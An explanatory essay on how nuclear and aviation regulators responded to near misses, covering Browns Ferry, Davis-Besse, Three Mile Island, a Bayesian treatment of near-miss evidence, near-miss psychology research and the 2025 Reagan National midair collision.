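On 22 March 1975, a worker at Browns Ferry used a candle to check the airflow around a temporary seal in the cable room below the controls. According to an NRC blog account reproduced in Kearney (2015), the flame ignited the seal and the fire spread into the reactor building, where it burned many of the cables for systems needed to shut the plant down safely. The operators managed to shut it down anyway, and nobody was hurt.

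The fire damaged the plant, so strictly speaking it was a small accident without casualties. *Fire When Not Ready*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety, calls it a near miss because the threat to the reactor mattered much more than the burned cables.

This hazard was also known beforehand. Federal regulations had included a general requirement for fire protection since February 1971. Inspectors had recorded a year and a day before the fire, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the cables at Browns Ferry did not meet good industry practice or the intent of the plant's own safety documents, but nobody corrected the fault.

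The NRC was less than three months old at the time of the fire, which NRC historians describe as the agency's first major challenge. It responded with recommendations in February 1976, technical guidance in May, and guidelines for older plants in February 1977. It also told every licensee to analyse its fire hazards and respond to the guidance, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Congress held hearings on the fire but left the remedy to the agency.

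The guidance was not binding. According to the NRC's *Fire Protection Program for Operating Nuclear Power Plants* (1980), the text of the final rule, the agency's general provisions led to a number of disputes with plant owners over whether particular methods were good enough. The NRC proposed a binding rule on 29 May 1980 to settle them. The commissioners discussed it at three meetings in October and published it on 19 November, and it took effect on 17 February 1981.

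The best-known part of the rule, Appendix R, requires owners of plants licensed before 1979 to protect the duplicate systems that can shut a reactor down, so that one fire cannot disable them all. Owners can do this by keeping the systems' cables at least twenty feet apart, which some plants found impractical, or by putting fire barriers between them. Plant owners objected to applying the rule to arrangements that NRC staff had already approved. The staff had first meant it only for the unresolved disputes, but according to an NRC letter to licensees, the final version imposed some sections on all the older plants, regardless of earlier approvals. The rule survived a court challenge by the utility Connecticut Light and Power. According to *Insights From 44 Years Of NRC Fire Protection Inspections* (Boulden, 2024), governments around the world have since used Appendix R as a model for their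 own basic requirements.

The rule's content came from the fire. The NRC had been developing fire requirements since 1975, and most of the technical work was complete two years before the Three Mile Island accident. Disputes over guidance would also have given the agency a reason to write a rule even without an accident at another plant.

Three Mile Island may have affected the last step. The NRC worked from guidance for three years before the accident, proposed a rule fourteen months after it, and finished the rule less than six months later. The final rule was stricter than the staff had intended, and in the same year the agency made emergency planning a condition of a licence. Two inquiries had just accused the agency of putting the industry's convenience first, which gave it good reason to override old approvals. But rulemaking is often slow, and the disputes might have ended by 1980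 anyway. Without Three Mile Island, the NRC would probably still have written a fire rule, perhaps later and with more exceptions for plants whose arrangements it had already approved.

### The hole in the reactor lid

In March 2002 Davis-Besse came close to a serious accident again. Workers repairing cracks in a nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel found a cavity beside it. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through the cracks and evaporated, and the acid left behind had eaten through more than six inches of steel over an area of 20 to 30 square inches. Only a thin stainless steel liner still held back water at very high pressure, which it was not designed to do. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* classes the event as a near miss and notes that the workers found the cavity by chance.

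In 1993 the industry and the NRC considered this kind of corrosion and agreed that it was unlikely to get far because somebody would notice the leak first, according to the NRC brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. By 2001 engineers had found the cracking problem at other plants. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the agency, said in *Regulating the NRC* (2002), by the Ohio public broadcaster Ideastream, that the NRC had begun drafting an order to shut Davis-Besse down that year but had not issued it. He was describing NRC documents he had obtained under freedom-of-information law. The NRC, which had missed the warnings of 1977, now had resident inspectors at every plant but still did not find the hole.

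The regulatory response was much stronger than in 1977. The NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to report on the state of their lids, and in 2003 ordered them to inspect the lids regularly. It set up a special panel to oversee Davis-Besse, which stayed shut for two years. In 2004 it issued another order, focused particularly on the company's safety culture, meaning whether staff put safety first and felt free to raise problems. The NRC moved the inspection requirements into its regulations in 2008, so this near miss eventually led to a binding rule for the industry.

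In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, the largest in its history. ENR's *NRC Proposes Record Fine Against Davis-Besse Plant's Operator* reports that $5 million of it was for restarting the plant in 2000 without finding and stopping the leaks. The other $450,000 was for giving the agency false information. The total was 35 times the NRC's 1979 fine against the operator of Three Mile Island, which came before Congress raised the legal maximum. But the corrosion cost the company far more than the fine, since ISHN's *NRC seeks $5.45 million fine* puts the cost of the repair shutdown at $600 million.

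The NRC also investigated itself through an internal task force, which had an observer from the state of Ohio and reported on 30 September 2002. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two within two months, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The agency could therefore change procedures quickly without as much outside pressure as in 1979. But no independent body had the job of asking whether the NRC needed replacing, as Kemeny's commission did then.

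Members of Congress asked for an investigation. GAO (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, called the corrosion the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. But no president appointed a commission, the NRC did not stop licensing across the industry, and Congress did not overhaul nuclear regulation. By the time the public heard about the hole, the reactor was already shut down and nobody needed to evacuate.

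### Comparing the four events

The entries on public awareness and available remedies are judgements, not measurements.

| | Browns Ferry, 1975 | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Davis-Besse, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public awareness | Moderate; congressional hearings | Very low | National within hours | Moderate; mostly after the danger had passed |
| Visible emergency | A fire inside the plant | None | Five days of alarm and evacuation advice | None; the reactor was already shut |
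| Who knew first | Plant staff | Plant staff, then the manufacturer and the NRC | Plant staff, with the public only hours behind | Plant staff, then the NRC |
| Remedy available | In part; standards were too general | Yes; clearer instructions | In part; many proposals needed work | Yes; inspect or replace the lids |
| Highest response | Binding rule, after five years of guidance | Inquiry, with no instructions to other plants | Statute, though mostly orders and agency rules | Orders, a record fine and later a binding rule |

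Davis-Besse in 1977 had the simplest remedy of the four near misses but the weakest response, so an available remedy was not enough to produce change. Even without a frightened public, the NRC imposed binding requirements after Browns Ferry and after the 2002 corrosion, but these requirements dealt with the particular hazard, fire or corroded reactor lids. Only Three Mile Island led to changes in training, emergency planning, control rooms and the running of the NRC itself. It was also the only one that the public followed as an emergency, and the only one after which a president appointed a commission.

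The difference between the NRC's responses to the 1977 and 2002 events at Davis-Besse is the hardest to explain. The reforms after Three Mile Island may have made the agency more responsive by 2002. But it had issued guidance within fourteen months of the Browns Ferry fire, before those reforms, so inexperience cannot fully explain its inaction after 1977.

Physical evidence is a more promising explanation. Burned cables and a hole in a steel lid were hard to dispute, whereas in 1977 the plant recovered and the only evidence of danger was an engineer's estimate of what would have happened at full power. The type of fault may matter as much. Damaged cables and lids fitted the old preoccupation with equipment, but operators misreading an instrument did not. The four cases cannot separate these explanations, because the event with the least physical damage was also the one that mainly involved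 human error.

It is also unclear from these cases which feature of Three Mile Island mattered most, because it had the worst damage, the most publicity and the longest emergency, and it happened when the country was already divided over nuclear power. By 2002 utilities had not ordered a new reactor for more than two decades, so opponents had less to oppose.

The cases are also not independent of each other. The NRC finalized the fire rule while it was responding to Three Mile Island, and that response had reshaped the agency by the time it dealt with the corroded lid. The 1977 event is well documented largely because investigators looked for its causes and warnings after Three Mile Island. Most of the other stuck valves appear in the Kemeny commission's findings only as part of a total.

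## Does a near miss show that a system is safe or dangerous?

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, relief valves had stuck open at Babcock and Wilcox reactors at least nine times without a meltdown. From this record, a plant manager could have concluded that stuck valves were a nuisance, because operators had coped every time, while an engineer could have concluded that valves stuck so often that some crew would eventually fail to cope. Each would have been partly right, and probability theory gives a way to work out which had the better case.

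### The two parts of the estimate

The rate of disasters depends on how often something dangerous begins and on how often it ends badly:

disaster rate = rate of near misses × chance that a near miss becomes a disaster

Eight near misses in ten years raise the estimate of how often dangerous events occur, since there could have been none, but lower the estimate of how likely such an event is to cause casualties, since all eight caused none. An analyst can combine the two using Bayesian statistics, starting with a belief and revising it as evidence arrives.

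Suppose the analyst gives the first part, λ, a Gamma(*a*, *b*) distribution. Its mean is *a*/*b*, as if the analyst had already seen *a* near misses in *b* years. The analyst gives the second part, *p*, a Beta(α, β) distribution with mean α/(α+β), as if α earlier events had ended in disaster and β had not. The analyst then observes *n* near misses and no disaster over an exposure *T*, which could be measured in years, flights or reactor-years (one reactor running for one year).

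The probability of that record is proportional to λ^n e^(−λT) × (1−p)^n. Combining it with the starting beliefs adds n to a, T to b and n to β. The beliefs about λ and p remain independent of each other, so the analyst can multiply their means:

estimated disaster rate = (a+n)/(b+T) × α/(α+β+n)

The table shows this calculation for an analyst who knows very little, with a, α and β equal to 1 and b equal to ten years. The numbers are only illustrative.

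| | At the start | After ten years with no near misses | After ten years with eight near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses a year | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Chance that one becomes a disaster | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| Disasters a year | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.045 |

After eight near misses in a decade, the estimated rate of disaster is 1.8 times what it would be after a decade with none. The estimated frequency of near misses is nine times as high, but the estimated chance that each one ends in disaster is only a fifth as high.

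But the estimated risk of disaster after eight near misses is still slightly lower than at the start, because ten years without a disaster are evidence too. An industry spokesman can therefore truthfully call the decade reassuring compared with what people feared at the start, and a critic can truthfully call the near misses a bad sign compared with a decade in which nothing went wrong.

### When near misses should reassure

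The critic's comparison has a simple general form. Dividing the estimate after n near misses by the estimate after none, over the same exposure, gives

(1 + n/a) ÷ (1 + n/(α+β))

This ratio is greater than 1 when a is smaller than α+β, and less than 1 when a is larger. The number of near misses changes the size of the effect but not its direction. With the starting beliefs in the table, even a thousand near misses would not quite double the estimate, because the ratio approaches a limit of (α+β)/a, which is 2.

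So near misses should reassure only if a exceeds α+β. In practice, this means the analyst already had good evidence to expect many dangerous events but knew little about the last barrier that stops them from becoming disasters.

This condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Each earlier near miss in the same system was both a dangerous event and a test of the barrier, so m of them raise both a and α+β by m. Since this doesn't change which of the two is larger, a long history of near misses cannot by itself make the next one good news.

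Near misses are reassuring only if some of the evidence about the rate of hazardous events did not also test the barrier. The clearest case is a new barrier, such as an untried warning system at an airport where aircraft have strayed onto the runways for years. With a = 20 and α+β = 2, if the system stops the next eight aircraft, the estimated disaster rate is 0.28 times what it would have been with no such events. In this case the manager is right to be reassured.

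Sometimes a near miss should change nothing. The Social Policy Institute at Washington University in St Louis points out that tornadoes are highly random, so a nearby strike gives the neighbours no new information about their own future risk. In the formula, a and α+β are both very large here.

The calculation also makes three assumptions that can be false. The first is that every near miss tests the barrier equally hard. The Davis-Besse reactor was at only 9 per cent power when its valve stuck in 1977, so its escape was weak evidence about a reactor at full power. The second is that λ and p are unrelated. If careless management both causes more near misses and weakens the last barrier, then after a run of near misses the danger is greater than the formula implies. The third is that nobody repairs anything between near misses, but a company that fixes the cause of each one lowers the rate.

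### Why new technologies produce bigger surprises

An accident changes the estimated risk more when a technology has little history. Suppose two analysts both expect one severe reactor accident in 20,000 reactor-years. The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study gave about that figure for a core melt, but the rest of this example is hypothetical. The first analyst holds the belief firmly, as Gamma(1; 20,000), and the second holds it loosely, as Gamma(0.1; 2,000). Both then see one accident in 500 reactor-years.

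| | Firm belief: Gamma(1; 20,000) | Loose belief: Gamma(0.1; 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Calculation after one accident | 2 ÷ 20,500 | 1.1 ÷ 2,500 |
| Estimate after | about 1 in 10,250 | about 1 in 2,270 |
| Increase | nearly 2 times | nearly 9 times |

The analysts agreed before the accident, but their estimates now differ by a factor of more than four. Neither made a mistake. Their estimates differ because the first analyst was, in effect, weighing the accident against 20,000 reactor-years of experience and the second against only 2,000.

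This is a reason for the public to react more strongly to one accident in a new technology than to one in an old technology with the same official risk estimate. An expert who thinks the public is overreacting may trust the earlier estimate more. The two sides then disagree about how good the original safety analysis was, and the accident alone cannot resolve that. In both cases the estimate returns to its old level only after 20,000 further reactor-years without another accident, counting the 500, so experience will not resolve it soon either.

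### What people conclude from a near miss

In experiments, people tend to treat a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), an article for managers that they wrote with Peter Madsen, describes the case. A manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft, short of time, skips a peer review and does not investigate a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission goes smoothly. In another, the flaw causes trouble, but the spacecraft can still transmit data because it happens to be well aligned with the sun. In the third, the alignment is unlucky and the mission fails.

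The manager made the same decisions in every case, and only luck separated the near miss from the failure. Participants still rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure.

In their second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley had students decide each day how to operate a simulated vehicle. The students could look up estimates of damage to its wheels, and their payoffs depended on their performance. Everyone saw the same failure data, but the group that also read a paragraph about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often.

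These students might be defended on the grounds that they did something like the calculation above and decided that the barrier was strong. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their analysis suggested that people felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If that is right, the students kept roughly the same probability in mind and worried about it less.

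*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) is a later study that included both members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters. According to a press release on Newswise, people in both groups chose less insurance if they had experienced a near miss, and some chose none. Those who had escaped an earlier storm by chance were also less willing to evacuate.

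### The resilient and the vulnerable reading

People can also read a near miss as a warning. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) compared two descriptions of a near miss, as a disaster that did not occur and as a disaster that almost happened. People who took the first view underestimated the danger and made riskier decisions. The second view counteracted this effect and encouraged precautions. The same pattern held for household evacuation before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, among people with varying levels of expertise.

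In *Close encounters*, an article on the disaster-prevention site PreventionWeb, Dillon calls these the resilient and the vulnerable near miss. People with a resilient reading see the escape as proof that the safeguards work, and people with a vulnerable reading see it as proof that disaster almost happened. In terms of the formula, the first group is thinking about the low chance that a near miss becomes a disaster, and the second about how often near misses occur. Both ignore half of the evidence, but for most starting beliefs the frequency of near misses, which the resilient reading leaves out, matters more.

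Treating a near miss as evidence of resilience is sometimes more reasonable than it looks in the experiments. Tinsley and colleagues define near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance, and exclude cases where last-minute heroics averted a crisis. So in their scenarios, crediting the safeguards is a mistake by definition. After a real near miss, people may not know whether luck or a safeguard saved them, and they often disagree about this.

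It is also uncertain how much more careful people become when they see a near miss as a sign of danger. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, told some participants about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences, others about one with obvious signs of harm, and others nothing. People in the first group were less likely to protect themselves against a hurricane than people in either of the other groups. This does not show whether hearing about the harm made people more careful than hearing nothing, so a frightening near miss might only prevent the complacency that a harmless one would cause.

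The researchers have explained this response in several ways. In 2008 they emphasised a feeling of lower risk. Dillon's article attributes the effect to how bad people imagine the consequences would be, not how likely they think the event is. The 2015 study found that people who escaped without obvious damage felt more optimistic in general, but their willingness to take risks did not change. In all of these explanations, the change is not mainly in the estimated probability, so repeating the official odds of a disaster would probably not correct it.

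Dillon and Tinsley ran all of these experiments themselves, mostly with imagined events, so the finding has less independent support than the number of papers suggests. Evidence from real storms is less clear. Dillon describes work by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina in 1996 after people in South Carolina had evacuated. Dow and Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached later that year, and found that the unnecessary evacuation had played only a minor part in people's decisions. For South Carolina, Bertha was more a false alarm than a narrow escape, so the result does not refute the experiments, but people evidently do not always relax after a disaster misses them.

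A near miss can also harm performance without making anyone complacent. In a driving simulator study by the psychologists Dariusz Dolinski and Ewa Odachowska, drivers in a busy city were almost three times as likely to crash in a dangerous situation if they had just had a near miss, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Crash Risks May Spike Immediately After a Near Miss*. This effect concerns the period shortly after the event, so it has little bearing on how an organisation should learn over years.

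### What airlines learn

Organisations have more reason than individuals to study near misses, because they have few disasters to learn from. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) suggested that an organisation can make up for this by examining each event in more detail and from several points of view, and by learning from events that nearly happened as well as those that did. They also recognised that near misses are hard to interpret, because when a pilot avoids a collision, the organisation has evidence both that the danger is real and that its pilots can avoid it.

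*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) tested whether American airlines learned from near misses, using data from 1990 to 2007. The study used fixed-effects Poisson regressions, a method for counts of rare events that compares each airline mainly with its own record at other times. Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses with obvious dangers, but not after those that gave no clear warning.

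According to a Georgetown University press release, *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, the danger in a near miss was obvious only when the event fell into a recognised category that people knew had caused accidents before. On this account, airlines learned from near misses partly because of earlier crashes. They learned least from unfamiliar kinds of near miss, which might reveal faults that nobody knew about.

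Part of the improvement after an accident could be due to chance, since an airline that has had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next. But chance should affect airlines this way after either kind of near miss, so it does not easily explain the difference between them. The less obvious near misses may also have been less dangerous, in which case airlines were right to spend less effort on them. The regressions cannot fully exclude that.

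A risky practice can succeed repeatedly before it causes an accident, as happened with Southwest Airlines Flight 1455. In March 2000 the aircraft went off the end of a runway at Burbank, California, broke through a metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had used a steep, fast approach that had worked before, but the runway was fairly short for a Boeing 737. Investigators concluded that the accident would probably not have happened on a longer one. The earlier successes had come in easier conditions, so they were weaker evidence of safety than their number suggested.

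Even a good count of near misses needs careful interpretation. Madsen and colleagues cite a month of surveillance at four airports when no aircraft collided on a taxiway but some came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Near-collisions | Aircraft interactions | Near-collisions per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York (JFK) | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
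| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had by far the most near-collisions, but Memphis had the highest rate. The researchers ask whether Atlanta is more dangerous or just better at keeping aircraft close together safely. According to the press release, aircraft at Atlanta were in near-collision conditions 31 per cent more often than at Minneapolis–St Paul, but the counts in the release give Atlanta a slightly lower rate. Each airport had so few events that one more or one fewer could change how the two rank.

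Unreported near misses distort safety comparisons between organisations. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* notes that workload, fear and an organisation's culture suppress reports of near misses more than reports of actual harm. An analyst who relies on the number of reported near misses may therefore mistake an organisation that reports more honestly for a more dangerous one.

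### How the NRC scores a near miss

The NRC avoids some of these problems by calculating how close each event came to disaster. Its staff have done this since 1979 through the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. A precursor is a near miss that contains the first steps of a known path to disaster, which for a nuclear plant means damage to the reactor core.

The analysts take the failures that occurred, such as a failed pump and a stuck valve, as given and enter them into a computer model of that plant. The model includes a probability of failure for each of the other pieces of equipment and operator actions that could still have prevented core damage. From these the analysts calculate the chance that the event would have ended in core damage, called the conditional core damage probability. If the fault was a hidden weakness, such as a broken back-up generator, they calculate how much it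 raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates the probability that a near miss could have led to core damage. It classes an event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. It estimated about six in a thousand for the corroded reactor lid that workers found at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002.

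This method replaces the general guess about p with a separate estimate for each event. Adding up the estimates and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives a rough rate of core damage. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years produce ten precursors that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to core damage, and one that had a one-in-ten chance. The estimates add up to 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11, so the rate is about one per 9,100 reactor-years. The one serious event contributes ten times as much to this rate as the other ten together, whereas a simple count would give it one-eleventh of the weight.

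The NRC's analysts also do not treat a good outcome as proof of safety. They score an event by what could have happened from that point, and the fact that it did not happen does not affect the score. This is a formal way of reading a near miss as a sign of vulnerability, and the score limits how much people can exaggerate the danger.

But the score is only as accurate as the model of the plant. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of many pumps, but they have much less evidence on how often a tired crew will misread an instrument in an emergency they have never seen. A fault that the model leaves out adds nothing to the score, which is the same weakness that airlines had with unfamiliar near misses.

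*Application of Bayesian Networks and Information Theory*, a study of mid-air collisions, takes a similar approach in aviation. It uses reports of simple operational errors to estimate the likelihood of serious losses of separation, in which aircraft come too close together. Minor errors are common enough to provide plenty of data, though each one is only partly relevant to a collision.

### From companies to legislatures

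The experiments do not directly show that legislatures ignore near misses because legislators are complacent. Participants made decisions about their own insurance, their own evacuation or a simulated project, whereas legislators decide as a group, usually about risks to other people, and rarely experience the near miss themselves. Dillon notes that researchers had not yet studied which interpretation prevails when some members of a group see a near miss as a sign of resilience and others see it as a sign of vulnerability.

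If risk analysts and NASA staff tend to find near misses reassuring, as the experiments suggest, appointing experts will not remove the problem. If the same facts lead to different decisions depending on how they are described, the first convincing account of an event may matter a great deal, especially when it comes from the company that had the near miss. Legislators may also find it easier to act on a near miss that resembles a past disaster, as airlines did, though studies of airlines have not shown this for legislators.

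Tinsley, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023, attributes organisations' failure to learn partly to dysfunctional leadership and partly to more basic psychology. Legislators also have less reason to act than companies, which may lose their own aircraft or reactors if they ignore a near miss. A legislator who ignores one probably loses nothing unless disaster follows soon, and has many other demands on their time.

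A lack of legislation also does not prove that legislators misread the event. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and a proposed rule would halve the rate of disasters. With the earlier estimate of 0.025 disasters a year after a quiet decade, the rule would save $125 million a year on average. After eight near misses the estimate is 0.045, and the rule would save $225 million a year. The near misses therefore change whether the rule is worth its cost only if it costs between $125 million and $225 million a year.

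For an established technology, a legislature that reasoned perfectly might therefore change nothing after many near misses. The range of justified responses would be much wider for a new technology, where one accident can raise the estimated risk ninefold. The company might also have fixed the fault already, in which case a new law would mainly matter for competitors that had not had a similar near miss.

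## Why do near misses in aviation seldom change the rules before a crash?

Pilots and air traffic controllers file more reports of near misses than people in almost any other industry, so aviation regulators can seldom claim they were not warned. The United States built its national reporting system after a warning in 1974 was shared only within one airline. Half a century later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, had thousands of records of helicopters passing close to airliners in Washington. It moved the helicopters' route only after a collision killed 67 people.

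### The ridge near Dulles

In October 1974 a controller cleared a United Airlines crew to approach Dulles airport, west of Washington. The crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet and narrowly missed a ridge. The airline learned of the incident through an anonymous reporting scheme for its staff and warned its own crews about the misunderstanding, according to the accident report quoted in US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*.

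About six weeks later, on 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 received the same clearance for the same runway. They began descending from 7,000 to 1,800 feet when they were still about 40 miles from the airport, according to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, although the minimum altitude there was 3,400 feet. The captain noticed the higher figure on his chart, but the crew kept descending. The aircraft hit the ridge, and all 92 people on board died.

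The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, gave the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause of the Flight 514 crash. Various organisations had noticed for several years that it was unclear what an approach clearance allowed pilots to do, and the NTSB found that the FAA had not responded to these concerns. A shared warning might have saved the flight, but the FAA had already heard about the general problem without acting on it.

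### Reports without punishment

The FAA announced a national reporting programme about five months after the crash, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. It first planned to receive the reports itself, but pilots had reason to distrust this because the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power over pilots, therefore collected the reports instead, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System began work in 1976.

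Anyone in aviation can send NASA a safety report. Its analysts remove identifying details and return a dated slip that proves the person reported. Federal rules bar the FAA from using a report to punish the person who wrote it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who broke a rule by mistake can also use the slip to avoid a fine or suspension if the report went in within ten days. The FAA can still record the violation, and it does not waive the penalty for deliberate acts, for pilots who were not competent to fly, or for pilots it had found in violation during the previous five years.

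NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and sends alerts about the most worrying ones to the FAA and others, but it cannot order anyone to act on them. Anonymity also prevents investigators from going back to a reporter months later.

Airlines and the FAA later added reporting programs for pilots and controllers. Controllers filed 520 reports about Reagan National, Washington's city airport, between January 2011 and August 2023. By 2025 the FAA already had the warning, so it did not need to pass from one airline to another, as it had needed to in 1974.

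### The helicopter route beside Reagan National

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with American Airlines Flight 5342 over the Potomac, killing all 64 people on the airliner and the three soldiers. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the investigators' full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026).

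The helicopter was following Route 4, which ran along the river's east bank and passed under the approach to runway 33. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glide path. An altimeter could be wrong by 100 feet and still be within its permitted tolerance. Of 523 helicopter flights that investigators checked on that part of the route, 260 exceeded the limit at some point.

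Helicopters and airliners seldom met at the most dangerous place, because only 5 to 7 per cent of airliners arriving from the south landed on runway 33. When they did meet, pilots relied on seeing and avoiding one another. Controllers routinely approved this because enforcing the standard distances between aircraft would have meant holding helicopters back and making some airliners abort their landings and try again.

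The NTSB found several separate records of close encounters, which used different definitions.

| Record | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | Close calls between helicopters and airliners near the airport | 85 |
| Cockpit collision-avoidance systems | April 2023 to March 2025 | Instructions to a pilot to climb or descend, within 10 nautical miles | About 15 a month |
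| Radar tracks | January 2018 to February 2025 | Airliners and helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 500 feet of each other | 348 |
| Radar tracks | January 2018 to February 2025 | The same, within 1,000 feet | 4,067 |
| FAA's automated risk system | October 2021 to December 2024 | Within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | About 390 a month |

The last row is the source of the best-known figure, which The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes as more than 15,000 instances of aircraft coming "dangerously close". That description overstates the danger, because many of these encounters were legal and routine. The usual minimum in this airspace is 1.5 miles sideways or 500 feet vertically, but it does not apply once a pilot has agreed to keep clear by sight. The 348 passes within 500 feet are a better count of near misses, and they still amount to roughly one a week for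 seven years.

### Who knew

The FAA's air traffic organisation, which runs the control towers, had access to nearly all of these records but had not used the radar data to track close encounters. Its automated system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Its reviewers classified none of them as a near collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in those years. According to Homendy, the reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. If the pilots had agreed to keep clear by sight, a close pass could be within the rules and so raise no concern.

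The Army knew much less. It had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data and did not take part in the scheme through which airlines and the FAA pool theirs. Its local brigade had never filed a report of a near collision in the area. Helicopter crews often could not have known about one, because only aircraft fitted with collision-avoidance equipment receive its alerts. PSA Airlines, which operated Flight 5342, reviewed its own pilots' reports and alerts, sometimes months late, but could not see the FAA's radar data.

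Warnings were also common enough that controllers could stop noticing them. In the half-hour before the collision, the tower's conflict alarm was audible during 18 of the controllers' radio transmissions. According to research cited by the investigators, 81 to 87 per cent of alarms are false or unnecessary. The alarm for Flight 5342 looked and sounded like the others, and the controller responded about six seconds after it began.

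### What the FAA refused

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the area where the 2025 crash happened. That near miss prompted a group of tower controllers to propose moving or closing the part of Route 4 beside the airport. They made similar proposals in later years. Senior managers did not adopt the proposals, and members of the group recalled that the managers never explained why.

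The controllers also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused because its specifications reserved that term for hazards on the ground. In 2023 the regional approach centre asked for fewer arrivals per hour. Its manager told investigators that the request went no higher because it was "too political". The FAA also could not show that it had done the annual helicopter route reviews its own orders required.

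The NTSB has recommended since 2008 that aircraft be required to carry ADS-B In, which shows pilots where other aircraft are by receiving their broadcasts, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). Since 2020 aircraft in busy airspace have had to broadcast their position through ADS-B Out, but they need not carry the receivers. After two sightseeing aircraft collided in Alaska in 2019, killing six people, the NTSB again pressed the FAA to require receivers on passenger flights. In November 2024 the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate, so even a fatal crash had not changed the rule. Flight 5342 had no receiver when it collided with another aircraft ten weeks later. In the NTSB's simulation, a receiver would have alerted its crew 59 seconds before the collision, about 40 seconds earlier than the equipment they had.

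### Six weeks after the crash

The government immediately restricted helicopter flights near the airport. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB issued urgent recommendations, and Homendy called the arrangement an "intolerable risk", as reported in FLYING's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair*. On 14 March, 44 days after the collision, the FAA removed that section of Route 4 from its charts. It also stopped using two of the runways during the few helicopter flights it still allowed. The NTSB judged that this went further than its recommendations. The FAA later reduced the arrival rate temporarily as well.

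The FAA did in six weeks what its controllers had first suggested more than a decade earlier. It needed no new legal power or technology. The investigation did reveal some things, such as how little vertical space the route left, but the FAA could have worked that out from its own charts. It most likely delayed because moving the route would have inconvenienced helicopter operators and slowed a crowded airport, and nobody outside the FAA was holding it responsible for the risk of leaving the route where it was.

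After the crash, a near miss at the same airport drew a much stronger response. On 1 May 2025 a Black Hawk heading for the Pentagon came within about 0.4 miles and 200 feet of a Republic Airways flight, according to Fox 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport*. Before the crash, about 390 encounters a month had met the definition used by the FAA's automated system, which covers aircraft that close or somewhat farther apart. The May near miss led to an NTSB investigation, and within days the Army suspended its flights to the Pentagon. As in the research on airlines, people took a near miss seriously when it resembled a known accident.

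### Nearly two years without a law

The NTSB completed its investigation in January 2026 with 74 findings and 50 recommendations, including 33 to the FAA and eight to the Army. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) quotes Homendy saying that the conditions for the crash were in place long before that night. The NTSB's probable cause statement begins with the FAA's placement of the route and its failures to review the data and act on recommendations.

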